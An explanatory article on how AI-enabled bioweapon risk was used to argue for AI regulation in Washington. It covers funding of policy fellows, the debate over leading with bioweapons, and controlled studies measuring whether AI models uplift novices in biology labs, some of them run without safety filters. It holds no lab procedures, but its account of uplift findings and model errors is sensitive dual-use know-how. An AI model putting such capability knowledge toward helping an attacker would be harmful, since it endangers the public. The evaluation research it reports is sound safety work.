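# The use of AI-enabled bioweapon risk to argue for AI safety policy in Washington

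## What Politico reported in 2023

Since 2023, people who want the United States government to regulate advanced artificial intelligence have often warned that an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon. Much of the dispute over that argument goes back to two articles by Brendan Bordelon, a technology reporter at Politico. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* appeared on 13 October 2023, and *When Silicon Valley's AI warriors came to Washington* on 30 December. Bordelon described a network of researchers, think tanks and congressional fellows, funded by donors in the effective altruism movement, that pressed Washington to act on catastrophic AI risk.

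### The movement, its funder and its interest in pathogens

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to try to do the most good. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traced it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities. Early adherents worked mostly on global poverty, infectious disease and animal welfare. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) described how many had turned to humanity's long-term future by 2023. Their main concern was how very capable AI might affect that future. They use the term "existential risk" for a risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe.

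The main grantmaker in Bordelon's reporting was Open Philanthropy, which is funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It recommends grants, and the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, pays many of them, so both names appear in the records. Matsakis put Open Philanthropy's spending on preventing harm from future AI models at more than $330 million by October 2023.

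A movement worried about extinction has reason to talk about pathogens. Most weapons do their damage where someone uses them, but a contagious organism copies itself and spreads to people who never came near the attacker, so a small group could in principle do harm far out of proportion to its means. An engineered pandemic is therefore one of the few ways to kill a large share of humanity that require no assumptions about machines with goals of their own. The risk also fits the funder's criteria for choosing causes. Coefficient Giving (2025), which was called Open Philanthropy until that November, considers how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, how little philanthropic money it already attracts, and how much additional funding could achieve. It expects advances in synthetic biology to raise the risk of new bioweapons, and it thinks better detection and response are achievable.

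In discussions of AI and biology, uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with other resources, usually the internet alone. Novice uplift is the gain for people without laboratory training, and expert uplift is the gain for trained biologists. The difference matters for policy because a large novice uplift would increase the number of people who could attempt an attack, while expert uplift would mostly affect what a much smaller group could do.

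### The October article: salaries and grants

Bordelon's main finding in October was that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The funding went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a young nonprofit that trains technology specialists and helps them find temporary posts in Washington. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was leading the chamber's work on AI with Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Each of these three colleagues had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Lazzaro (2023), summarising the article in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, added a fourth senator, Richard Blumenthal, who had recently unveiled a plan to license AI developers and whose fellow had joined directly from OpenAI.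 Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, and for the House Science and Senate Commerce committees.

All of this was legal. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows people from outside organizations to work in government temporarily, and Lazzaro cites it as the reason a nonprofit may pay a fellow's salary on Capitol Hill or in an agency. Bordelon's sources objected to the conflict of interest.

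The arrangement predates Horizon. When Open Philanthropy advertised the first round of fellowships in 2021, it cited older programs as models, including one run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science, where 100 offices had shown interest in 30 congressional fellows in 2019. Such fellows appeal to offices because someone else pays for the specialist. As late as October 2026, Irwin (2026) reported in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign Congress is...* that no House member appeared to have anyone on their personal staff who worked only on AI, though Representative Nathaniel Moran was about to hire one. With so few specialists on staff, a dozen fellows could matter a good deal, but offices also had reason to want them whatever the funder hoped for.

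Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy had spent nearly $3 million on the first cohort. Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* gives the exact figure as $2,869,940 and dates it to January 2022. Of the 15 fellows Open Philanthropy lists, ten went to think tanks and other policy organisations, three to executive agencies and only two to Congress, one in Heinrich's office and one with a Senate Commerce subcommittee. Rounds and Young are not on the list, so their fellows must have arrived later. Lazzaro called the influence covert, which is a strong word given that Open Philanthropy publishes its fellows' names and employers, though few voters would think to look there.

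The same list helps explain why AI and biosecurity kept coming up together in Senate offices. Open Philanthropy set up the programme for "AI or biosecurity policy" and funded it from both grant areas. Two of the first 15 fellows went to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a leading academic group that studies epidemics and biological threats.

Bordelon also reported that the RAND Corporation, a large policy research organisation with long-standing ties to the Pentagon, received two grants in 2023, $5.5 million for AI and $10 million for biosecurity. Public records support these amounts but give broader purposes. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation* describes the $5.5 million, awarded in April, as support for "fellowships and research on emerging technology", to be spent at the discretion of RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny. He put it into a technology policy training programme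 and a research fund. Grantable's *The Rand Corporation*, a compilation of tax filings, lists the $10 million as general support. Good Ventures recorded another $10.5 million in October, the month of the article, again at Matheny's discretion and partly for a new centre on China. With one smaller grant, the 2023 total from this source comes to about $26.7 million, considerably more than the two grants in the article, and much of the money had no particular tie to biology.

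### The replies, and the question of who gets chosen

Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that Horizon was a separate organisation. *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*, a hostile article in the partisan magazine The New American, reports him as saying that Horizon's founders had started the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy until they could set up their own legal entity, and that Open Philanthropy had no say in screening, training or placing fellows.

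Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, gave a fuller defence in an interview for The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). He said he had run the project independently from the start, and that Horizon took no policy positions and refused money from donors who wanted to use the fellowship to obtain specific policy outcomes. Fellows get about ten weeks of part-time training, then talk to possible hosts until both sides agree on a match. The fellow and host then decide what the work will be. As examples, he cited auditing AI tools for equity, technology infrastructure in Africa, and a federal programme that sent out free COVID tests and masks, none of which is about human extinction.

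The AI researcher Deborah Raji also alleged a commercial motive, arguing that a licensing regime would entrench the few large companies able to comply with it, and that those companies had ties to Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, which gave some support to the claim about ties. Levine replied that rules aimed at the most powerful models would impose costs on companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and spare start-ups and independent researchers, who build less dangerous systems.

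The best evidence of RAND's independence is that the terms of the gifts let Matheny choose the projects. This protects RAND from instructions, but it does less to address the worry that RAND and its funder share an outlook, because a donor has little need to instruct people it chose for their judgement. The funder already knew Matheny's work and said it was impressed by it. He had founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank funded mainly by Open Philanthropy, where Zwetsloot also worked before starting Horizon.

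Horizon has said that it does not screen applicants for ideological alignment, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Yet a 2022 document mentioned candidates who shared the funder's interest in catastrophic risks. Similarly, Open Philanthropy's 2021 call for applicants said it wanted to help "individuals interested in our priority areas" try out policy work, and it sought people with an interest or expertise in the long-term effects of AI and biosecurity. Applicants had to send a statement of motivation. The duties listed for congressional fellows included drafting legislation.

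These statements are compatible, but only just. A biosecurity fellowship could hardly avoid asking applicants to care about the subject, but it can do so without asking what they believe about it. Still, people who want to spend a year or two on catastrophic risk will probably take it more seriously than most of their colleagues do. Levine's point about separation is weaker for the first cohort than for later ones, because Open Philanthropy issued that cohort's call in its own name and reserved a say in whether fellows could renew. However, a person close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that fellows disagree about effective altruism and export controls, and some have published essays against the apocalyptic view of AI. The documents show that the programme selected fellows for their interest in the subject, but not that it tested their beliefs.

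### The December article: a culture clash over bioweapons

In December Bordelon turned from staffing to the culture clash between the effective altruists arriving in Washington and the people who already worked on technology and biosecurity policy there. This time he focused on bioweapons. The example of an AI-assisted biological attack made catastrophic risk concrete for officials who had little patience for talk of rogue machines. The critics in his article doubted the evidence for such an attack and thought the subject drew attention from harms that AI was already causing.

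Some of those critics were biosecurity researchers whom Bordelon did not name. They had an obvious reason to ask for anonymity, since Open Philanthropy is an important source of grants in their field. But readers cannot tell how many of them there were, how senior they were, or whether they were competing with the newcomers for money and attention. Their remarks are decent evidence that some specialists resented the campaign, but weak evidence of what the funder or the fellows intended.

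Much of the rest of the two articles is better supported. Grant records confirm most of the funding, the placements are public, and witnesses gave their warnings about AI and biological weapons in open hearings. Bordelon inferred that fellows carried the funder's priorities into legislation. His most speculative suggestion was that the network settled on bioweapons as a tactic, and neither article cites an instruction to lead with biological threats. One of his best-known examples was also weaker than it looked, since Young's office said that its biosecurity fellow had little to do with AI policy.

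Other reporting from the same weeks makes a single coordinated message seem even less likely. A week after the October article, Matsakis surveyed the new AI think tanks and found groups pushing for limits on advanced models or tighter controls on chip exports to China. Daniel Colson, who led one of them and had once been active in effective altruism, told her that it focused mainly on superintelligence. A simpler explanation for the prominence of pathogens is that one funder had two priorities, AI and biosecurity, and funded people who cared about both. Those people would have tended to connect the two subjects without anyone asking them to.

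### What later reporting added

Zwetsloot said in November 2023 that Open Philanthropy was meant to be one funder among several, and that Horizon now had to raise money widely. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings, lists $11,837,990 in grants from Good Ventures for 2023, about 99% of the total listed for that year. The largest grant listed for 2022, almost $6.5 million, came through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which passes on money from individual donors, so the entry does not identify the original donor. Among the smaller sources, the Packard Foundation gave $75,000 in 2024. On the narrow question of dependence, the later figures support Bordelon's account and, if anything, strengthen it.

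Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. It planned to advise more donors while continuing its partnership with Moskovitz and Tuna. Other donors had supplied over $100 million in 2024 and more than twice that by November 2025.

Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* counted more than 50 Horizon placements and reported that every fellow who had finished the programme had stayed in policy or public service. Founders Pledge advises donors, recommends Horizon to them and has given about $1 million to RAND, so its favourable account should be discounted somewhat. By July 2026, Horizon had more than 100 fellows and alumni, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026).

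The Washington Examiner counted nine congressional placements in Republican offices and six in Democratic ones, a split that does not fit well with the idea of a partisan operation. Its reporting focused more on computer chips than on pathogens, although one fellow, at the Commerce Department's export control bureau, had studied whether export controls could reduce combined AI and biological risks. The Examiner also came close to finding a case that would settle whether fellows influence policy. In August 2025 Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced a bill to give American buyers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips, a cause that many effective altruists support. The Examiner asked his office whether the fellow had helped shape the bill, and the office did not respond.

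## The arguments for and against putting bioweapons first

### The case for leading with them

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued for putting bioweapons first when he testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in July 2023. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023), he sorted the risks of AI by when he expected them. He said bias, misinformation and threats to privacy were already present. Within two or three years, people might misuse AI to cause large-scale destruction, especially through biology. In the longer term, there might be highly autonomous systems that nobody could control, which at the extreme might threaten humanity as a whole. He asked the senators to concentrate on the risks two or three years away.

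Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether its models could supply knowledge that an attacker would not find on Google or in textbooks. Amodei said they could supply some of it, but "incompletely and unreliably". He expected that models two or three years later, in roughly 2025 and 2026, might well fill in all the missing pieces unless developers added safeguards. Outsiders could check little of this forecast because it rested on a trend and on a study that he described only in outline. He offered private briefings to any senator who wanted more.

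He wrote openly that the long-term risks were too abstract and distant for policymakers to address directly, and that it might be best to approach them through nearer risks "that serve as practice for them". He wanted mandatory safety tests for new models. Biological misuse and other national security risks would come first, but the tests could also cover bias or a system's ability to escape human control. A senator who cared only about terrorism could therefore vote for testing requirements that someone worried about extinction also wanted.

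It is also much easier to write a rule with a clear trigger for biology than for "superintelligence". Holden Karnofsky, a former chief executive of Open Philanthropy, used weapons advice to novices as his main example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under such a commitment, a developer that finds a specified dangerous ability in a model must have specified protections in place or delay the model. Karnofsky thought no model in 2024 was capable enough to pose this risk, but a developer can make the commitment before one is.

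Bioweapon risk concerned both parties. TRT World's *US senators alarmed over bioweapons risk by AI* (2023) reported alarm among Democrats and Republicans at Amodei's hearing. That December, Senator Rounds told reporters that a biological war was the AI scenario that kept him up at night. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, quoted in CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, also accepted that AI could create new ways to obtain harmful pathogens.

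In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a dialogue between the pseudonymous writers Orpheus and hath, Orpheus describes 50 to 70 meetings in May and June 2023, while working with the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Orpheus spoke of "global security risks" and included loss of control in a longer list of dangers, not hiding it but rarely making it the main point. In the comments on the dialogue, Orpheus recalled drawing on an overview in which malicious use felt "less speculative" than rogue AI. This is evidence that Orpheus chose what to emphasize with the audience in mind, though Orpheus does not describe opening with pathogens.

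Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, defended the concern itself in Bordelon's December article, saying that data on possible catastrophes is always limited "because they haven't happened yet" and that this does not make worry about them unfounded. Critics had also called his organisation's pandemic work speculative until COVID arrived.

Berger is right that nobody should wait for an attack before studying the risk of one. But his argument applies to every catastrophe that has not happened, including ones that never will, so it can't show that bioweapons should come first. The COVID comparison also makes the case look a little stronger than it is. Before 2020, people could estimate the odds of another pandemic from a long record of natural ones, but there is no such record for AI-assisted attacks.

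### The objection from evidence

In December, Deborah Raji criticized a study by researchers with Open Philanthropy funding, which had suggested that large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, could greatly speed up the development of bioweapons. She said that anyone who looked into the research for a minute would find material "you can literally Google". Bordelon did not name the study, so readers cannot check her description of it. Whether or not she is right about the study, help that a search engine also gives does not count as uplift.

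One of the unnamed researchers in the same article told Bordelon that Washington had skipped research on the question "Is there risk?" In this account, officials came to take the danger for granted because they kept hearing about it. *Propaganda or Science* made a similar criticism of the advocates themselves. A researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which was close to effective altruism, had argued in a paper that developing a weapon is a far greater obstacle than knowing how to make one. The essay reported finding no mention of that paper on the movement's main forums.

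The most careful statement of the objection came a year later in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel et al., 2024), by thirteen researchers at AI companies, universities and a research institute. They start from the premise that a claim of increased risk needs both a threat model (an account of how AI would lead to harm) and a sound way of testing it. They then examine the two threat models that most of the literature uses.

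In one threat model, a language model helps someone find information and plan an attack. Peppin and colleagues, like Raji, compare that help with what the internet already offers, and they report that studies making this comparison had not shown a statistically significant uplift. They add that finding information is an early step. An attacker must still obtain materials and equipment, have the skill to produce a working weapon, and release it. None of the studies they found had measured how better information changed the odds of completing the later steps.

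The other threat model concerns specialised biological tools, which are models trained on data such as protein or DNA sequences. These might help someone design a new and more dangerous biological agent. Peppin and colleagues reply that the tools were still unreliable, that the data needed to improve them was scarce and expensive, and that using them well took expertise. This would confine the danger mainly to states and other sophisticated groups, who would still have to make what they had designed. The paper concludes that existing models posed no immediate risk. It recommends studying every step from using a model to carrying out an attack, paying more attention to specialised models than to general chatbots, and basing policy on better-tested accounts of harm.

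The chain of steps needed for an attack keeps the chance of success low, but AI help with one step can still raise it. To use invented numbers, suppose one would-be attacker in ten gets the information right, and one in a thousand of those manages everything else. The chance of success is then 1 in 10,000. A model that doubles the first figure also doubles the overall chance, to 1 in 5,000. Whether that matters depends on how bad an attack would be and how many people try. The chain rules out added risk only from people who could not complete some other step even with AI's help.

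The other difficulty is timing, because Peppin and colleagues reviewed models from 2023 and 2024. They also wrote that dismissing the risk would be "irresponsible", and Amodei himself had said that the models available when he spoke were unreliable. The paper is therefore evidence against claims made in 2024 that chatbots were already arming terrorists, but it has little bearing on a forecast about 2026. *How to Solve AI Biosecurity*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that OpenAI, whose tests the paper cites, had reversed its assessment by April 2025.

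### The suspicion of other motives

In Bordelon's October article, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the focus on cataclysm "speculative science fiction" bordering on "fearmongering". He said the network's message to lawmakers was that they should be terrified and that only the network could help. He thought limits on who may work on "risky" AI would favour today's leading companies. He also thought Congress would give AI one burst of attention and then move on, so a mistaken priority would be hard to correct.

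Open Philanthropy answers that rules for the most powerful models burden the largest companies most. Whether that is true depends on how the rules are written. A rule that applies only above some level of capability exempts a small start-up, but if the start-up grows, it will eventually face a compliance cost that its larger rivals have already absorbed. Amodei's testimony is unclear about whether the rules should have such a threshold. It recommends tests for "new and more powerful models" and, a few lines later, a legal requirement covering "all models".

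The companies also disagreed about licensing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged Congress to license developers, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in June 2023 that licensing looked like "picking winners". The economist Robin Hanson, a former effective altruist, suggested to Bordelon that many in the movement think a few closely watched companies are safer than many. If so, they would accept a concentrated industry even if they made no money from it.

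Biological risk matters particularly for open models, which anyone can download and modify, because a developer cannot recall a copy that turns out to be dangerous. Companies that sell access to closed models might gain from restrictions on open ones, but AI companies can also have a commercial reason to oppose regulation. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* has several authors who worked for Cohere or Mistral AI, which build language models and would have to comply with rules meant to prevent bioweapons. Both the paper's argument and Amodei's deserve an answer on their merits.

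Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher at Rutgers University, told Bordelon that her superiors at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had repeatedly pushed researchers towards "global catastrophic biological risks", at the expense of other topics, to win future grants from Open Philanthropy. The center replied that its work on large-scale biological threats long predated its first grant from the funder in 2016. It also said that it did not work on existential threats and had recently held only one meeting on AI and biotechnology, which Open Philanthropy did not fund. These last points respond less directly to Connell's claim, which was about catastrophic risks in general rather than extinction or AI. Hers is one person's account, but it is first-hand and on the record.

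Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation and an ally of the movement, told Bordelon that the advocates believed what they said about AI safety, and asked whether it was so strange to believe "that pandemics can be bad". He dismissed the idea that they were trying to distract Congress from present harms and said Congress could deal with both. Some critics also accepted that the advocates were sincere, including Connell, who said they firmly believed they were doing good.

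If the people giving these warnings are sincere, they are not part of a cynical plot. But their sincerity doesn't answer Connell's complaint, because a funder has little need to instruct people who already share its outlook, as with RAND. Showing that a warning is convenient for someone also doesn't show that it is false.

### The right danger, the wrong opening

Some of the sharpest criticism of putting bioweapons first has come from people who think AI is more dangerous than Amodei's testimony suggested. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), believes superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, which he wrote for MIRI in 2025, describes a dinner where he urged the other guests to tell an elected official what they really feared. The boldest guest suggested that AI might help Iran with nuclear material.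 The official replied that he worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years.

Soares thinks that listeners notice when a proposal is too small for the fear behind it. In his view, people who truly expected extinction would ask for more than annual safety reports. He had told friends who were drafting a California AI bill to be blunter, but when the bill failed, one of them concluded that it should have been milder. Soares admits that the episode fits both his view and his friend's. The friend later granted that blunt talk was working in 2025, but said it might not have worked in 2023.

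ControlAI, a campaign group whose American work Connor Leahy leads, briefs members of Congress directly on extinction and rejects policies that do not address it. Its adviser Leticia García Martínez did the same in Britain. Her *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* reports that one in three of the lawmakers she met publicly backed the campaign, although people had told the group that none would sign anything so strongly worded. These lawmakers had agreed to a meeting, and nobody briefed a similar group on bioweapons for comparison.

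Bioweapons and superintelligence also call for different remedies. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose halting dangerous advances in AI while keeping today's safe uses. A legislator who has heard only about terrorists would reasonably prefer to filter what chatbots tell their users.

Supporters of opening with bioweapons can answer that talk of rogue AI drew open scorn in 2023. Representative Valerie Foushee called existential risks "distractions pulled from the world of science fiction". Orpheus would now stress loss of control more and sees more appetite for it, which suggests that the best opening depends partly on the year. Advocates can also use both subjects together. *AI Safety Briefing*, a sheet written for Congress, opens with superintelligence and uses bioweapons as supporting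 evidence.

Biosecurity specialists raise a different objection, that AI may be the wrong place to begin a conversation about pathogens. In CSET's *AI and Biorisk*, Steph Batalis warned that focusing only on AI may draw attention away from existing gaps in biosecurity. CSET, a Georgetown think tank, published this warning although its main funder is Open Philanthropy. Drew Endy of Stanford has briefed Washington on biosecurity as a whole, and the Hoover Institution reports that his programme ran a half-day course for 20 congressional staffers.

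Jassi Pannu, a physician at the Johns Hopkins center, takes AI risks seriously but would divide attention differently. In *Testimony of Jassi Pannu, MD* (2025), she asked a House subcommittee for a law on gene synthesis, which is making DNA to order. Companies that do this can screen their customers and orders. She also said that specialised biological models get too little scrutiny compared with chatbots, and urged investment in outbreak detection and protective equipment. At the same hearing, Clarke argued in *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery* (2025) that cuts to public health had left the country less ready for any pandemic, whether natural or created with AI.

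Screening and public health measures are useful even if the fears about AI prove wrong. Yet Pannu and Representative Yvette Clarke were speaking at a hearing on "Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology", where concern about AI gave them the chance to ask for measures that have little to do with it. That is a fair point in favour of putting bioweapons first, though both would qualify that approach.

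### Falsehood, emphasis and motive

Accusations of alarmism often fail to distinguish three acts: making a false claim, choosing a true claim because it persuades, and using a true claim in place of a worry the speaker does not disclose. Leahy has argued that the third is dishonest. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Leahy and Gabe wrote that hiding beliefs in ways that predictably mislead people "is lying". A commenter objected that this may be misleading but is not what most people call a lie, and that backing a second-best policy is not dishonest. Someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can campaign for $15, provided they do not pretend that $15 is all they want.

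Suppose that in autumn 2023 an advocate called Dana has twenty minutes with a senator's aide. She wants Congress to require tests of advanced models. Her greatest fear is that humans will lose control of AI, but she also thinks AI-assisted bioterrorism is a real, if smaller, danger.

If Dana says that any chatbot user can already build a biological weapon, her claim is false and the charge of alarmism is justified. Even Amodei said otherwise in his testimony that summer.

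Suppose an advocate talks to a senator about AI-enabled bioweapons because the senator works on defence. She says that current models are unreliable, that some experts expect this to change within a few years, and that tests would give warning. She also mentions her other worries, including loss of control. She is being selective, as nearly everyone who visits a Senate office is, but she is alarmist only if she leaves out how uncertain the forecast is.

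Suppose Dana gives the same account of biological risk but keeps her main fear to herself. She is not exaggerating that risk, and she may be making AI sound less frightening than she believes it is. But the aide can no longer judge whether the bill is the right remedy. If better screening of DNA orders solved the biological problem, the aide would think the matter closed, but Dana would return with another reason for the same bill. The aide could uncover this by asking whether she would still want the tests if nobody could misuse AI for biology, and if she frankly said yes, she would no longer be concealing her main fear.

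Amodei passes that test because he named the long-term risks in his written testimony and explained the indirect approach. Orpheus, who kept loss of control on the list, also mostly passes. Soares, Leahy and Gabe direct their accusation of concealment mainly at people they do not name, so outsiders cannot easily check it.

### Where the positions part

Amodei and Raji disagree about whether the threat is real, and better experiments could narrow that disagreement. Experiments would not settle Soares's dispute with the advocates who prefer a milder message, because that dispute is about whether the message works, which does not depend only on how real the danger is. Venkatasubramanian and Batalis are most concerned that the message displaces action on other problems, such as biased software or old gaps in biosecurity. If Hammond is right that Congress can do both, their objection is much weaker,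 even if the biological threat turns out to be small.

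## Whether AI makes biological weapons easier to build

There is now strong evidence that AI gives people biological knowledge they would otherwise lack, much weaker evidence that it helps them do the laboratory work, and weaker evidence still that it makes a mass-casualty attack likely. People often warn about AI and bioweapons without distinguishing these three claims.

### What the public could check in 2023

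When Amodei testified in July 2023, the best-known public test was a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Can Large Language Models Democratize Access to Dual-Use Biotechnology?* (2023), Soice and colleagues asked students without scientific training to use chatbots to find out how someone might cause a pandemic. Within an hour, the students had names of candidate pathogens and an outline of how to obtain them. But no group did the same task with only a search engine, so the exercise could not measure how much the chatbots helped beyond what a search engine could provide.

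Two studies with comparison groups came out in early 2024, after the hearings and Bordelon's articles. At RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest had small teams play attackers and write plans, some using only the internet and others also using a language model. Experts graded the plans and found no significant difference between the two groups. OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students who had taken some biology. Participants with access to GPT-4 gave more accurate answers, by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale among the biologists and 0.25 among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant. These results gave Raji's complaint about Google some support at the time, though both studies used models from 2023 and assessed only written plans or answers.

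### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, organised the largest test of novices in a wet lab, a laboratory where people handle real biological material. It ran from June to August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent eight weeks on five tasks that together stand in for constructing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Nobody taught the participants laboratory techniques or told them which materials to use, and the staff who graded their samples did not know which group had produced them.

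Three of the tasks made up the core workflow. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without AI (6.6%).

Dividing the first percentage by the second gives a risk ratio of 0.79, so people with AI finished about four-fifths as often as people without it. But only nine people finished, and chance could easily have produced that gap. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have come out ahead. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true ratios that fit the data, runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data therefore fit anything from AI cutting a beginner's chance of success by three-quarters to AI more than doubling it. The trial found no significant uplift, but it could easily have missed a large one.

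Hong and colleagues chose the size of the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of participants would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it, but far fewer did. They calculate that, at the success rate they saw in the internet group, a trial this size would detect a doubling of the odds only about 36% of the time.

Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and in people's ability. They estimated that the chance of succeeding at a "typical" task was 1.42 times as high with AI, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. For the core workflow, the estimate was 1.32. They devised this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the result they had committed to in advance, but it makes a very large effect unlikely for models of that generation.

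Other results suggested that AI helped modestly. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the internet group. On one task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on that task.

The trial is hard to compare with a real attempt because some of its conditions made the work easier and others made it harder. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to find, and never asked participants to join the tasks into one continuous project. But participants could not study at home, ask another person for help or continue after eight weeks. Some also made poor use of the models; for example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their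 work for advice. An earlier pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), used a similar comparison but had too few participants to support a firm conclusion.

The models tested are also no longer the newest. In a post for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, a member of the trial team noted that four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. The team member proposes running such trials about every six months, though each result would still lag behind the newest models.

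### Why tests on a computer look so different

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026) found a far larger effect. The team, mainly from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, gave novices eight sets of difficult biology problems to solve on a computer. Ten people without a scientific background alternated between working with and without AI. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one longer task each, either with or without AI. People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

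On four of the problem sets, Zhang and colleagues could compare the novices with experts who had the internet but no AI. The novices with AI beat the experts on three. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, which makes the novices look somewhat better. The comparison between novices with and without AI is stronger evidence. Those without AI could search the web as much as they liked, so the gain from AI was beyond what they could find on Google.

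The studies' different tasks can explain much of the difference in their results. Newer models can't explain it, because both studies used models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Zhang and colleagues' participants started with a question that an expert had written, and they earned credit for a correct answer. Active Site's participants had to work out what to ask, notice when an answer was wrong, and then do the work by hand. One undetected error could set them back days, and they counted as successful only if they completed all three core tasks.

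Zhang and colleagues found that, on computer-based tasks, models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, perhaps because novices who can't tell good answers from bad ones discard some of the good ones. By mid-2025, then, AI gave novices a large advantage in biological knowledge but a much smaller one in producing results in a laboratory.

### Bad advice or unskilled hands

Many people took the Active Site result as proof of the importance of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions convey poorly. Better models might not help the novices much if they failed because they lacked that skill, but could help a great deal if they failed because the models gave them bad advice.

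In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND reexamined the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). They looked closely at one task in the workflow, which began with planning on a computer. The original analysis suggested that 56 people had planned correctly but only 12 of them went on to succeed, which made it look as though nearly four in five had failed in the laboratory.

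The notebooks were evidence against that interpretation. Many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong materials, then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people made their last attempt with a plan that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, or 41%, about twice the rate that the original count implied. The researchers traced many of the failures to incorrect advice from the models. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

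This weakens the most reassuring reading of the trial, but it isn't a new measurement of uplift. Rodriguez and colleagues examined only the AI group, so they can't say how many people in the internet group had a workable plan. The 29 may also have been more capable than the rest, in which case better advice would not bring everyone else up to 41%. Even when a model now gives the right answer, a beginner still has to understand it. Only another trial with people could show how much difference that makes.

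In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), SecureBio scientists Jia, Bostock and Mak argue that the term “tacit knowledge” lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a person can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or weeks without it, but that learning to diagnose a failure nobody has documented takes years. They think the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills.

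The trial partly supports them. More than half of the internet group succeeded at a task that the researchers had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. Yet very few novices in either group completed the whole workflow, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that they needed to watch someone do the work.

Experienced scientists' intuitions about beginners may also be unreliable. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports predictions from 77 people who did not yet know the result: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The table gives the median predictions for the share of novices who would complete the core workflow.

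| | Internet alone | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

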